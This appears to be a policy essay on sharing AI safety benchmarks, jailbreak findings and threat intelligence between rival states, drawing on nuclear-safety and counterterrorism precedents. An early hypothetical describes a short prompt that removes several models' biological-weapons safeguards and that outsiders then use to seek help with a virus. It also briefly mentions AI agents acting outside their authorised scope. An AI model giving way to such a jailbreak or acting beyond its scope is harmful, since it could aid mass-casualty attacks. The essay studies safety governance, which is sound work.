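# Sharing AI safety benchmarks and threat intelligence between rival states: precedents and incentives against it

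## What can be shared, and between whom

Companies that build advanced AI models, and the governments that oversee them, know a good deal about how those models can cause harm, including which tests a model failed, which safeguards users have broken, and who has tried to steal or misuse a system. Companies share some of this knowledge with one another, governments share some with their allies, and both publish some of it. Much less passes directly between rival states, even where an accident or attack involving one side's models could hurt the other. The most important rivalry in AI is between the United States and China. Hostile states have had to decide before whether to share this kind of information with each other, about nuclear weapons, terrorism and software flaws.

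A hypothetical case illustrates the different kinds of information there are to share. A laboratory is testing its newest model before release when a staff member finds that a short, simple prompt removes the model's biological-weapons safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse to help with dangerous pathogens. She tries the prompt on other companies' models, and it works on most of them, including a rival state's leading model. Ten days later, the laboratory's security team notices a group of strangers using the same prompt to ask for help with a virus.

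The laboratory could now share its test questions, the results, the method its testers used to get the best performance out of the models, the prompt itself, a report on the strangers, or just the news that misuse is under way. The drawbacks of sharing these six things differ so much that it makes little sense to give a single yes or no to "sharing safety information".

### Six kinds of information

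The tester began with a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It measures a model's dangerous capabilities or how well its safeguards hold. One example is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), AILuminate combines standard prompts in twelve hazard categories with common criteria for judging the answers, an evaluation system that pools several judges, and a scale of safety grades.

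A laboratory that receives another's test questions can check its own models without first writing the tasks, but sharing the questions makes them less useful to the sender for future tests. A model that has trained on a benchmark's contents may score higher on it than on tasks it has not seen, a problem that testers call contamination. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a testing programme in July 2026 that withholds the test data from models before testing, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A good measure of a harmful capability could also guide someone who is trying to build it, as *In Which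 Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out.

An evaluation is the whole testing of a model, including benchmarks, attempts to break the safeguards and trials with human users. Usage varies, however. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation" and the whole exercise a "testing run", but notes that others call these a "benchmark" and an "evaluation".

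The results of the invented evaluation would show how often each model answered dangerous requests with and without the prompt. An early version of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark made a similar comparison, testing a system first with unmodified prompts, as a baseline, and then under attack. A receiver learns from such results how dangerous or poorly protected a model is. If the model is the sender's own, the sender also discloses how advanced its technology is. A score alone is also hard to use, because the test settings can change it. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to record the model version, the company serving the model, the amount of reasoning they allowed it and whether its safeguards were on. A sender that wants a rival to trust its results has to include some of these details, which start to reveal its method.

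That method includes elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance in a test. Evaluators need it because a model on its default settings may not show everything it can do. They reword the instructions, change the settings, run the tasks again and record what helped. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using a handful of test items for first experiments, about 70 to 80 per cent for this tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score, so that the tuning does not inflate it.

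A receiver of elicitation methods gets more accurate tests and possibly a better model, while the sender gives away the work that went into finding them and perhaps some of its lead. Bucknall and colleagues consider elicitation techniques particularly sensitive to share for this reason. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which improved language models' performance on many tasks and is now in the system prompt of some reasoning models, the standing instructions under which a model works. In the invented case, the laboratory could disclose that the safeguards fail without disclosing how its testers then got the best biological answers from the model.

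The prompt reveals a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or in a model's safeguards that an attacker can exploit. (Practitioners call a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards a jailbreak.) The recipient can use it to repair the affected models, but the sender has handed over a working attack, which may still succeed against the sender's own model if its engineers have not finished repairing it. The sender's government also loses any use its intelligence services might have made of the flaw in the rival's model. The laboratory could wait to share the prompt until it has repaired its own model. It could also warn the rival that such a prompt exists without giving the wording, but the rival's engineers would then have to search for it while the strangers already have it.

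Threat intelligence, a term from computer security, is information about who is attacking or misusing systems, how they do it and which systems are exposed. NIST's *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes raw indicators, such as a suspicious internet address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, from intelligence, which someone has analysed or enriched enough to support a decision. *Cyber threat intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, makes the same distinction, classifying a list of malicious addresses as data and an assessment of who is likely to attack whom, and with which techniques, as intelligence.

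A threat intelligence report lets the receiver block an attack it has not yet suffered, but it also reveals something about what the sender can detect. Johnson and colleagues warn that security logs can expose an organisation's detection capabilities, and attackers who learn of these may change their methods or targets. Sharing between rival states is harder still because the attackers may work for the receiver.

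The last and least detailed item is an incident notification, which is notice to an affected or rival party that a harmful event has happened or is under way. The receiver gains time to act, while the sender admits a failure and may reveal where it is weak. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading American AI companies, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it.

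A notice to a rival state does not fit this scheme well. Like a report to a regulator, it follows a specific event, but the receiving state has no authority to punish the sender for staying silent. Near misses fall below the threshold of most reporting duties, and the Frontier Model Forum considers voluntary channels better suited to them. Such channels are still patchy even within a single country. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), organisations now learn about attack patterns, AI-specific failures and incident response in isolation, and share these lessons inconsistently, if at all.

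### Four routes

Companies can share this kind of information with each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. They have since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026. In May 2026 the Forum listed Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, all of them American companies or parts of one. The invented prompt could easily be shared in such an exchange, but it would not reach the rival state's laboratory that way.

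Governments share AI safety information with allies. Several have set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models, including the American CAISI (so named since 2025) and the British AI Security Institute. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of such institutes, brings together Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China or Russia.

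In direct sharing between rivals, one state or its companies give information to the other side. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Researchers often share information directly without going through their governments. Bucknall and colleagues found in 2025 that American and Chinese researchers collaborated more than those of any other two countries, on topics including AI safety, while cooperation between the two governments on AI was much more limited. However, academics publish most of their joint work, so others can read it too.

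A company's report to its own government affects what that government can later share abroad, because officials cannot warn an ally or a rival about a flaw that no company has mentioned. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores reporting to government separately from telling competitors, and it counts sharing between companies only if the information goes beyond what the company has already made public.

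The remaining route is to publish openly. This needs no agreement or trusted partner, so it is the easiest way to reach small developers, academics and governments outside the information-sharing groups. It also gives rivals access, since an official in Beijing can download a benchmark or a report as easily as an engineer in California. The publisher has little control over what either does with it, whereas the Forum's agreement limits its members to uses that serve safety and security.

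OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish reports on the misuse of AI, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites several of them. One is Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign that the attackers used AI to direct. Defenders in every country can learn from this account, but the attackers can also use it to see how much Anthropic noticed.

Some companies therefore keep two versions of a document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, which lets the company redact its publications to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. Vetted outside testers and government agencies may receive the full text. Redaction works for a safety framework, where the general reader loses some detail, but it works less well for the invented prompt, because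 the few words a publisher would have to cut are the ones other laboratories need for a quick repair.

### When each side values its lead

In an arms-race setting, each side values its lead over the other. That lead may be military, or it may be commercial or scientific if governments treat it as a source of power. Each side then judges an exchange partly by relative gain, meaning how much it gains compared with its rival. Information that helps both sides can look like a loss to the side in front if the other gains more from it. Bucknall and colleagues expect that a state that leads in strategic AI capabilities, or appears to, may decline to cooperate even on safety, because its rival could use the results or the access to catch up.

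Both states may still face the same danger. The invented prompt works on both sides' models, so a terrorist can use whichever is easier to reach, and an epidemic started with the help of either model can spread to both countries. Neither government can remove the danger by having only its own companies fix their models. Rivals share this interest mainly against rogue actors, meaning criminals, terrorist groups and AI agents that act outside their authorised scope. They have much less shared interest in stopping each other's armed forces and spies, and spies may find the same flaws just as useful as terrorists do.

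AI scientists argue in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that all nations and companies benefit from sharing certain safety information, even with competitors, because some safety advances confer very little competitive edge. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety. Much depends on which information is shared. The comparison is fair for information that only makes a product safer, but weaker for information that could also be used in an attack, since Boeing does not have to worry that Airbus will use a safety report to bring down its aircraft.

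Two questions remain: what rival states now share about the dangers of AI, and what discourages them from sharing more. Public evidence of current sharing is uneven because companies often announce their agreements, while governments seldom disclose what they have told a rival. A gap in the record therefore does not prove that nothing was shared. Motives are even harder to establish, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a government is staying silent to protect its lead or to protect a source.

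## How the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals

American officials have had to decide several times whether to help a nuclear rival keep its weapons safe, and the earliest case involved a lock. Enough of the record is now public to compare what they gave, what they refused and, in some cases, why.

### The lock and the speech

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm or launch the weapon without entering the right code, so the weapon is of little use to a thief or a mutinous officer. Early PALs were little more than combination locks set into the control and firing systems, but later designs reach deeper into the warhead. Some encrypt the settings that the firing system needs, so an intruder who gets past the lock still cannot produce a proper detonation. Some wreck the weapon if anyone tampers with it.

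Permissive action links (PALs) are locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States first wanted them for its own weapons in Europe, many of which sat at allied bases under light American guard. President Kennedy ordered PALs for those weapons in June 1962. The United States had much the same reason to want locks on Soviet weapons, since a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would do as much damage as one launched on Moscow's orders. The locks also would not make Soviet warheads more powerful or missiles more accurate.

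In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the general counsel of the US Defense Department, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Soviet readers of the speech could learn that such devices existed and what they were for. The government kept back the circuit designs, the codes and the way the lock connected to the warhead. Soviet engineers had to build their own version, and it remains unclear how much the speech helped them. Still, the idea alone could give a competent weapons laboratory a start, whereas a bare warning about a jailbreak would hardly do the same for an AI developer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) calls the episode cooperation, which is generous because the disclosure needed no Soviet reply.

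### Is complexity the obstacle?

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from such cases that a simple safety technology can be passed to a rival as an idea, because the rival's engineers can work out the rest. They cannot do this with a complex technology, because much of what makes it work is practical knowledge that specialists seldom write down. To share that knowledge, experts from the two countries have to work closely together, and the closer they work, the more they may reveal about their own weapons. Besides the Soviet locks, the relevant cases are American help to Russia in the 1990s and American refusals to share PALs with China and Pakistan.

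*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with PAL technology, the locks on nuclear weapons, and he took the request back to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

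The legal argument looks weak in China's case. The treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer weapons or control of them to anyone, but its ban on helping others acquire them covers only non-nuclear-weapon states. China had tested a bomb in 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition. The Clinton administration, which faced a similar request in the early 1990s, reportedly worried instead that helping with the locks would reveal too much about the design of American warheads, which is the danger Ding describes. By then a modern PAL was part of the warhead's inner workings, and an adviser could hardly explain how to fit one without discussing the warhead itself.

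The same worry came up over Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001, when American officials feared that extremists might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. They reportedly considered sharing PALs but decided against it, and instead offered equipment and training to protect nuclear sites. The legal objection was stronger in this case because the treaty does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistani officers were also wary, because an American lock might have contained a hidden way to disable their arsenal. Pakistan was a partner of the United States at the time, so hostility between the two governments cannot be the main explanation for the decision not to share PALs.

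After the Soviet Union broke up, by contrast, Los Alamos and the other American weapons laboratories worked closely and directly with Russian weapons institutes to secure warheads, nuclear materials and facilities. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped to start this programme, says that the two sides worked as peers. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45, so the Americans and Russians had less to learn about weapons from each other than China would have had from either. This fits Ding's argument, but politics could also explain the cooperation, since Russia was in turmoil, its nuclear complex was short of money and Washington badly wanted to prevent thefts.

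The dates of the two PAL decisions are better evidence for Ding. The United States told the Soviet Union about PALs in 1962, just after the two had come close to nuclear war, and refused to help China in 1982, when Washington and Beijing were cooperating against the Soviets. If good relations were what mattered, it should have done the reverse. However, the two decisions also differ in what the rival wanted. The Soviets had not asked for anything, while the Chinese wanted actual assistance, which an official could refuse without deciding whether a general description would be harmless.

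RAND applies the precedent to AI and shares Ding's concern about exposure. It recommends that the United States avoid advancing China's AI capabilities when helping to make Chinese AI safer, and suggests that risk management protocols or incident reporting would be safer subjects than technical ones. It also notes that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. The best evidence for this comes from two nuclear explosions in 1988.

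### The 150-kiloton dispute

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were complying, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Several senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough to catch a violation.

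The existing method was seismic. An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, and stations in other countries record their strength. Analysts then convert the average magnitude, M, into the explosion's yield in kilotons, q, using a formula based on tests of known size:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

A and B are constants from past tests, and the correction allows for differences in the rock. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that the hot rock deep under the Nevada test site weakens the seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets more of their energy through. An explosion of the same size therefore looks larger in Kazakhstan. When American analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, they estimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

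In 1977 the scientific panel advising the US Air Force's monitoring centre agreed that readings of Soviet tests needed a correction. It recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any of the tests. Some Soviet tests then appeared to break the limit, and during the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The random error in seismic estimates was also disputed. Officials described the estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of the readings from a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or below, and that a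 cheat could not count on the error being in its favour. Analysts could also have reduced the error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√Z, so three methods with a factor of two give about 1.5.

The two governments could have settled much of this by sharing data. Under the treaty's original protocol, each would give the other the yields of two past tests for every geologically distinct testing area, which would have let the other side calibrate its formula. But they were to do this only on ratification, which senators were holding up partly because of the uncertainty that the data would have reduced. They exchanged the data in June 1988, more than twelve years after the treaty's limits took effect.

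The Reagan administration preferred a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast it shortens. Analysts estimate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. But near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the explosion changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurement.

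CORRTEX also required each side to let the other's specialists work close to its nuclear tests. In 1987 weapons scientists from both countries joined the diplomats in Geneva, and the two sides agreed to try the methods together. They signed the agreement for this Joint Verification Experiment at the Moscow summit in May 1988. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Scientists from both countries measured the yield on site each time.

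The Nevada result was embarrassing for the United States. According to the *Washington Post*, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's limit of 150. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, using the method that American officials had called unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons. The State Department said that the test complied with the treaty. That may well be true, because a reading of 163 is within CORRTEX's stated margin of error for an explosion below 150, but American officials had been less forgiving of similar readings from Soviet tests. On the day of the second explosion, the administration said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

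The negotiators finished new verification protocols in 1990. These allowed on-site measurement, as well as seismic monitoring of any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Senate consented unanimously in September, and ratification followed on 11 December. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), the treaty was the first under which the two countries agreed to share data from their nuclear testing programmes.

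The United States and the Soviet Union shared data on nuclear test yields with each other more readily than with the public. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Soviet Union was willing to let the United States publish the yields of the Soviet test in the experiment and of five earlier Soviet tests, but that the US government refused. A former American negotiator declared in court that the two sides had never agreed on release. Independent seismologists therefore could not use the figures to check the US government's claims.

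Van der Vink and Paine believe that the long argument over accuracy was largely a way to put off a complete ban on testing, which the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it needs advance preparation at a known site and so can't detect secret tests. Van der Vink and Paine had a stake in the matter, since their employers, a consortium of seismologists and the Natural Resources Defense Council, both ran seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The Council, an environmental group, also went to court for the yield data. But Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan defence official, made much the same point in 1988, when he wrote that opponents of a test ban within the government saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues.

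The complexity of the technology does not easily explain one episode in this history. In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet government accepted a few months later. By then Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, and Washington withdrew the offer because its new technology export controls covered the seismographs. From 1986 American scientists from private organisations and universities installed seismic stations in the Soviet Union under agreements with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Seismographs were no simpler by then, but relations between the two countries had improved.

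The people who took part in the 1988 experiment valued the contact as much as the measurements. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada and later became Russia's minister of atomic energy. He thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Participants may well remember the experiment fondly, but Americans and Russians agree that it began the cooperation between their weapons laboratories. It gave their work in the 1990s a start that funding alone would not have provided.

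### The Chinese laboratories and the Cox Report

Chinese weapons scientists wanted a similar relationship. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University with discreet links to China's weapons programme, brought colleagues to Los Alamos in 1988 and invited Americans to Lop Nur in 1990. Hecker made his first two trips to China in 1994. He and his colleagues concluded that the safety of Chinese warheads depended heavily on careful handling. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, a design standard under which an accidental detonation of the high explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield. They also seemed to lack the less sensitive explosives that make an accident less likely.

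The Chinese hosts expressed interest in working on weapons safety, and Hecker recommended to the Department of Energy that the two countries cooperate on it, as well as on basic science, converting defence work to civilian uses, and nonproliferation. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards, and officials from six parts of the government supervised it. According to Hecker, most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

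The caution had some technical basis. While Hecker's delegation was visiting China's main weapons laboratory in October 1994, the laboratory's scientists carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur. The test helped demonstrate the principles of a more advanced warhead, a kind that would later let China put several on one missile. China used its last tests, in the mid-1990s, to make warheads smaller and lighter as well as safer, so an American who advised on the safety of such a warhead could easily have helped with the rest of its design.

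The programme that survived was modest but useful. Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 American and Chinese specialists spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The technology was complex, and Chinese scientists had learned parts of it during long stays at American laboratories since the 1980s. This work required close contact, but because the equipment was for tracking nuclear material, specialists could teach others to use it without opening up a warhead. Ding's distinction therefore seems to need refining, because how closely a technology is tied to a secret may matter more than how complex it is.

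A scandal in Washington ended the exchange. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. That October it widened the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had brought a CIA office in Taiwan evidence that China had detailed information about American warheads, including the W88, which arms submarine-launched missiles. The committee's report, first issued in classified form in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American weapons. In March the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had dismissed a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee.

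Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement and pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious but says that nobody has proved the claims of Chinese spying at Los Alamos, though as the laboratory's former director he is not a neutral witness. An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found in April 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up parts of its programme. The panel concluded that China had more likely used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. It also urged a separate assessment of the scientific contacts, noting their possible value for safety, command and control, and nonproliferation.

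Congress and the agencies paid little attention to that advice. Hecker describes no evidence that the leak came from the official exchange programme. The informant had come forward before the programme's first workshops, although laboratory visits went back to the 1970s. American officials now strongly discouraged contact with Chinese weapons scientists, and the Chinese government cut off all contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. Anyone in Washington who wanted to resume the work had to defend cooperating with a country that Congress had accused of theft.

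The scandal also hurt the Chinese scientists who had favoured the exchange. Hecker's Chinese colleagues told him that many people in China believed the Cox Report, and that even friends and relatives of the weapons programme's pioneers doubted the pioneers' achievements. When the Bush administration tried to restart contacts in late 2003, Qian Shaojun, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, head of the US agency responsible for the laboratories, persuaded his colleagues to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The United States never sent the letter, and the weapons laboratories did not resume their exchange programme.

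Complexity cannot explain this breakdown. American and Chinese specialists had demonstrated the same methods of protecting nuclear material before 1999, with China's weapons laboratory taking part. After the scandal, China confined such work to its civilian institutes, where it continued quite successfully. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. Ding's argument is more convincing about what kind of help a government will consider too revealing than about whether cooperation will last.

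Chinese weapons institutes began working with Russia's in the early 1990s, including on instruments for high-pressure experiments, and Hecker found signs that this cooperation continues. There is little public evidence about the work, but its known subjects are closer to weapons design than anything the Americans had approved. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues thought it possible that Russia had already helped China with PALs. If so, the American refusal had not kept the technology from China. After 1999 the United States also lost one of its few sources of information about the Chinese weapons programme.

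Civilian cooperation between the United States and China grew for some years, and in 2016 they opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing. Rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats. In July 2026, NTI brought American and Chinese experts together at the centre as part of an unofficial dialogue that began in 2018.

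## Terrorism warnings and cyber hotlines between hostile governments

An intelligence agency that learns of a terrorist plot in a hostile country may have only days to decide what to share, whereas nuclear specialists could take months. It often also wants to protect the informant or intercept that revealed the plot. Governments have still passed on such warnings, even to states they were trying to weaken in other ways. This is the closest precedent for telling a rival that criminals or terrorists are misusing an AI model, since in both cases neither government wants the attacker to succeed.

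### The duty to warn

American intelligence agencies have a written rule on warning endangered people, Intelligence Community Directive 191. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it in July 2015, but the principle goes back at least several decades, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015).

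ODNI's *Duty to Warn* applies when an agency obtains credible and specific information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. The agency must then warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting the victim. Victims can be of any nationality, and the target can be a person, building or institution. The directive does not mention rival governments, but if the target is a crowd in Moscow, the Russian authorities are responsible for protecting it.

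One senior officer confirms that the information is credible and specific enough for a meaningful warning, and a different officer decides whether to waive the duty. Agencies write their own procedures, for which the directive lists six acceptable grounds for a waiver:

- the victim or the victim's protectors already know of the threat;
- the victim is at risk only because of taking part in an armed conflict;
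- there is good reason to think that the victim is a terrorist, a direct supporter of terrorists, an assassin, a drug trafficker or a violent criminal;
- a warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources, methods or operations;
- the information came from a foreign partner, and a warning would endanger that partner's personnel, sources, methods or operations;
- there is no reasonable way to deliver a warning.

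If none of these applies, the agency should resolve any doubt about the threshold in favour of warning.

The ground about sources and methods lets agencies withhold many warnings, because almost any secret report could expose its source. To reduce this problem, the directive has analysts prepare an unclassified "tear line" where possible, a short version of the threat information that doesn't identify sources or methods. An officer can deliver it in person, by another verifiable means, or anonymously if nothing else would protect the source. If there is no time to consult before an attack, the agency can warn first and notify the FBI or the CIA within five days.

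A tear line can work because the receiver mainly needs to know who will attack, where and when, and can often do without knowing how the sender found out. But it also removes the evidence that would let a suspicious receiver judge whether the warning is true. Even the bare facts can expose a source if only a few plotters knew them. The rule also would not cover a plan to steal an AI model or cripple a computer network unless somebody was likely to be hurt or kidnapped.

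### The Russian tip about Tamerlan Tsarnaev

In March 2011 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, sent the FBI's office in Moscow a memorandum about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, an ethnic Chechen living in the Boston area, and his mother. The FSB described both as followers of radical Islam and alleged that he was preparing to join underground groups in Dagestan and Chechnya. On 15 April 2013, Tsarnaev and his younger brother set off two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than two hundred.

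The Inspectors General of the intelligence community, the CIA, and the Justice and Homeland Security departments (2014) reviewed how the US government handled the tip. The FSB had supplied telephone numbers and email addresses, but also two wrong dates of birth, and it had not named the underground groups. It had asked the FBI for information in return, including about any trip to Russia. It had described a danger to Russia, so an agent reading the memorandum had little reason to expect an attack in Boston.

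The FBI opened an assessment, the lowest of its three levels of investigation, which allows interviews and database checks but no search warrants or electronic surveillance. An agent searched databases, drove past Tsarnaev's home, visited his former college, and interviewed him and his parents. The agent did not ask about travel to Russia or speak to Tsarnaev's wife or former girlfriend. The FBI closed the assessment in June 2011 after finding no link to terrorism. The agent's supervisor later said the original information "wasn't enough".

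The FBI wrote to the FSB in August and October asking for more information, and the inspectors general found no sign that the FSB replied to either letter before the bombing. In September the FSB gave the CIA substantially the same information that the FBI already had. WBUR (2014), a Boston radio station, reports that Russia withheld details from its wiretaps until after the attack, and that these details might not have enabled the United States to stop Tsarnaev.

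A vague warning therefore takes up the receiver's time and gives it little to act on. The FBI needed facts pointing to a possible threat before it could use its stronger powers, and the FSB had given it mostly allegations. An analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Analysis of the FBI's Failure to Stop the Boston Marathon Bombings* (2014) points out that investigators have to spread their attention widely before an attack, whereas afterwards everyone knows which suspect mattered. Fully pursuing every weak tip would take agents away from other cases and intrude on many innocent people, but agents are blamed if they drop a tip that later proves right.

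The errors in the tip also remained after the investigation ended. Officials put Tsarnaev on the terrorist watchlist in October 2011, and the four resulting border records all had the wrong year of birth. A separate record, made at the FBI agent's request, had the right one. When Tsarnaev flew to Moscow in January 2012, this record did alert a border officer, who most likely told the agent. Nobody reopened the case. The agent said that the trip would not have changed what he did, but the FBI's attaché in Moscow called it "huge". The inspectors general thought that the trip warranted further investigation, but that it was impossible to know what would have followed.

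Both governments therefore share responsibility. The FSB sent too little information and did not answer questions, and the FBI failed to act on Tsarnaev's trip to Russia, which made the tip more believable. A single message was a poor way to handle a threat that developed over two years, because the FSB needed to know that Tsarnaev had arrived and the FBI needed to know what he did there.

### Saint Petersburg, Kerman and Moscow

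In December 2017 the CIA warned Russia of a plot to bomb Kazan Cathedral and other crowded places in Saint Petersburg. The FSB announced on 15 December that it had detained seven suspected members of Islamic State, and two days later President Putin called President Trump to thank him. According to the White House's *Readout of President Donald J. Trump's Call with President Vladimir Putin* (2017), the tip enabled the Russians to capture the terrorists just before an attack. The Kremlin likewise said the information "proved sufficient to find and detain the criminal suspects", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US intelligence tip thwarts bomb threat in Russia* (2017).

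The two governments were on bad terms at the time, mainly over Ukraine, arms control and Russian interference in the 2016 American election. But the FSB could check the tip by watching the suspects and searching their flat, so it did not have to trust American motives. Putin promised that Russia would pass on any information about threats to Americans, and in 2019 he thanked Trump for another tip about Saint Petersburg.

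The 2017 success warrants some caution. Three of the suspects denied the charges and claimed that someone had planted the weapons, according to RFE/RL's *Kremlin Says CIA Helped Russia Thwart Terrorist Attacks In St. Petersburg*. Both presidents were also talking about better relations that week and had reason to publicise a joint success. Still, each government acknowledged the other's role, which is unusual between rivals and makes the basic account easier to believe.

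The evidence about the warning to Iran is weaker. On 3 January 2024, two Islamic State suicide bombers killed at least 95 people in Kerman at a ceremony for Qasem Soleimani, the Iranian general whom the United States killed in a drone strike in 2020. American officials said afterwards that they had warned Iran privately. One official's statement to CBS News mentions only "a terrorist threat within Iranian borders". The *Wall Street Journal*, as summarised by Iran Times (2024), reported that the warning was early enough, and specific enough about the location, that it might have helped Iran stop the attack. Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (2024) dates the warning to more than a week before the bombing.

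RFE/RL reported that Iran's state news agency cited a diplomatic source who denied that any warning had come. A security source added that "even if" it had, Washington would only have been trying to protect itself against Iran's response. That may be partly right. A government that expects to be a suspect after an attack has a selfish reason to warn the victim beforehand, and this reason is strongest between enemies. The warning gave Washington little protection here, since Iranian officials blamed the United States and Israel anyway. Outsiders cannot tell whether Iran ignored the warning, received something too vague to use, or tried to act and failed. Iran Times says the government may have used the information to try to prevent the attack.

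On 6 March 2024 American officials warned the Russian government that Islamic State was preparing an attack in Moscow. They named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue, as a potential target, according to officials who spoke anonymously to The Washington Post. Officials and experts told the newspaper that giving an adversary a specific target was unusual because of the risk to sources. The next day the American embassy publicly advised US citizens to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for 48 hours.

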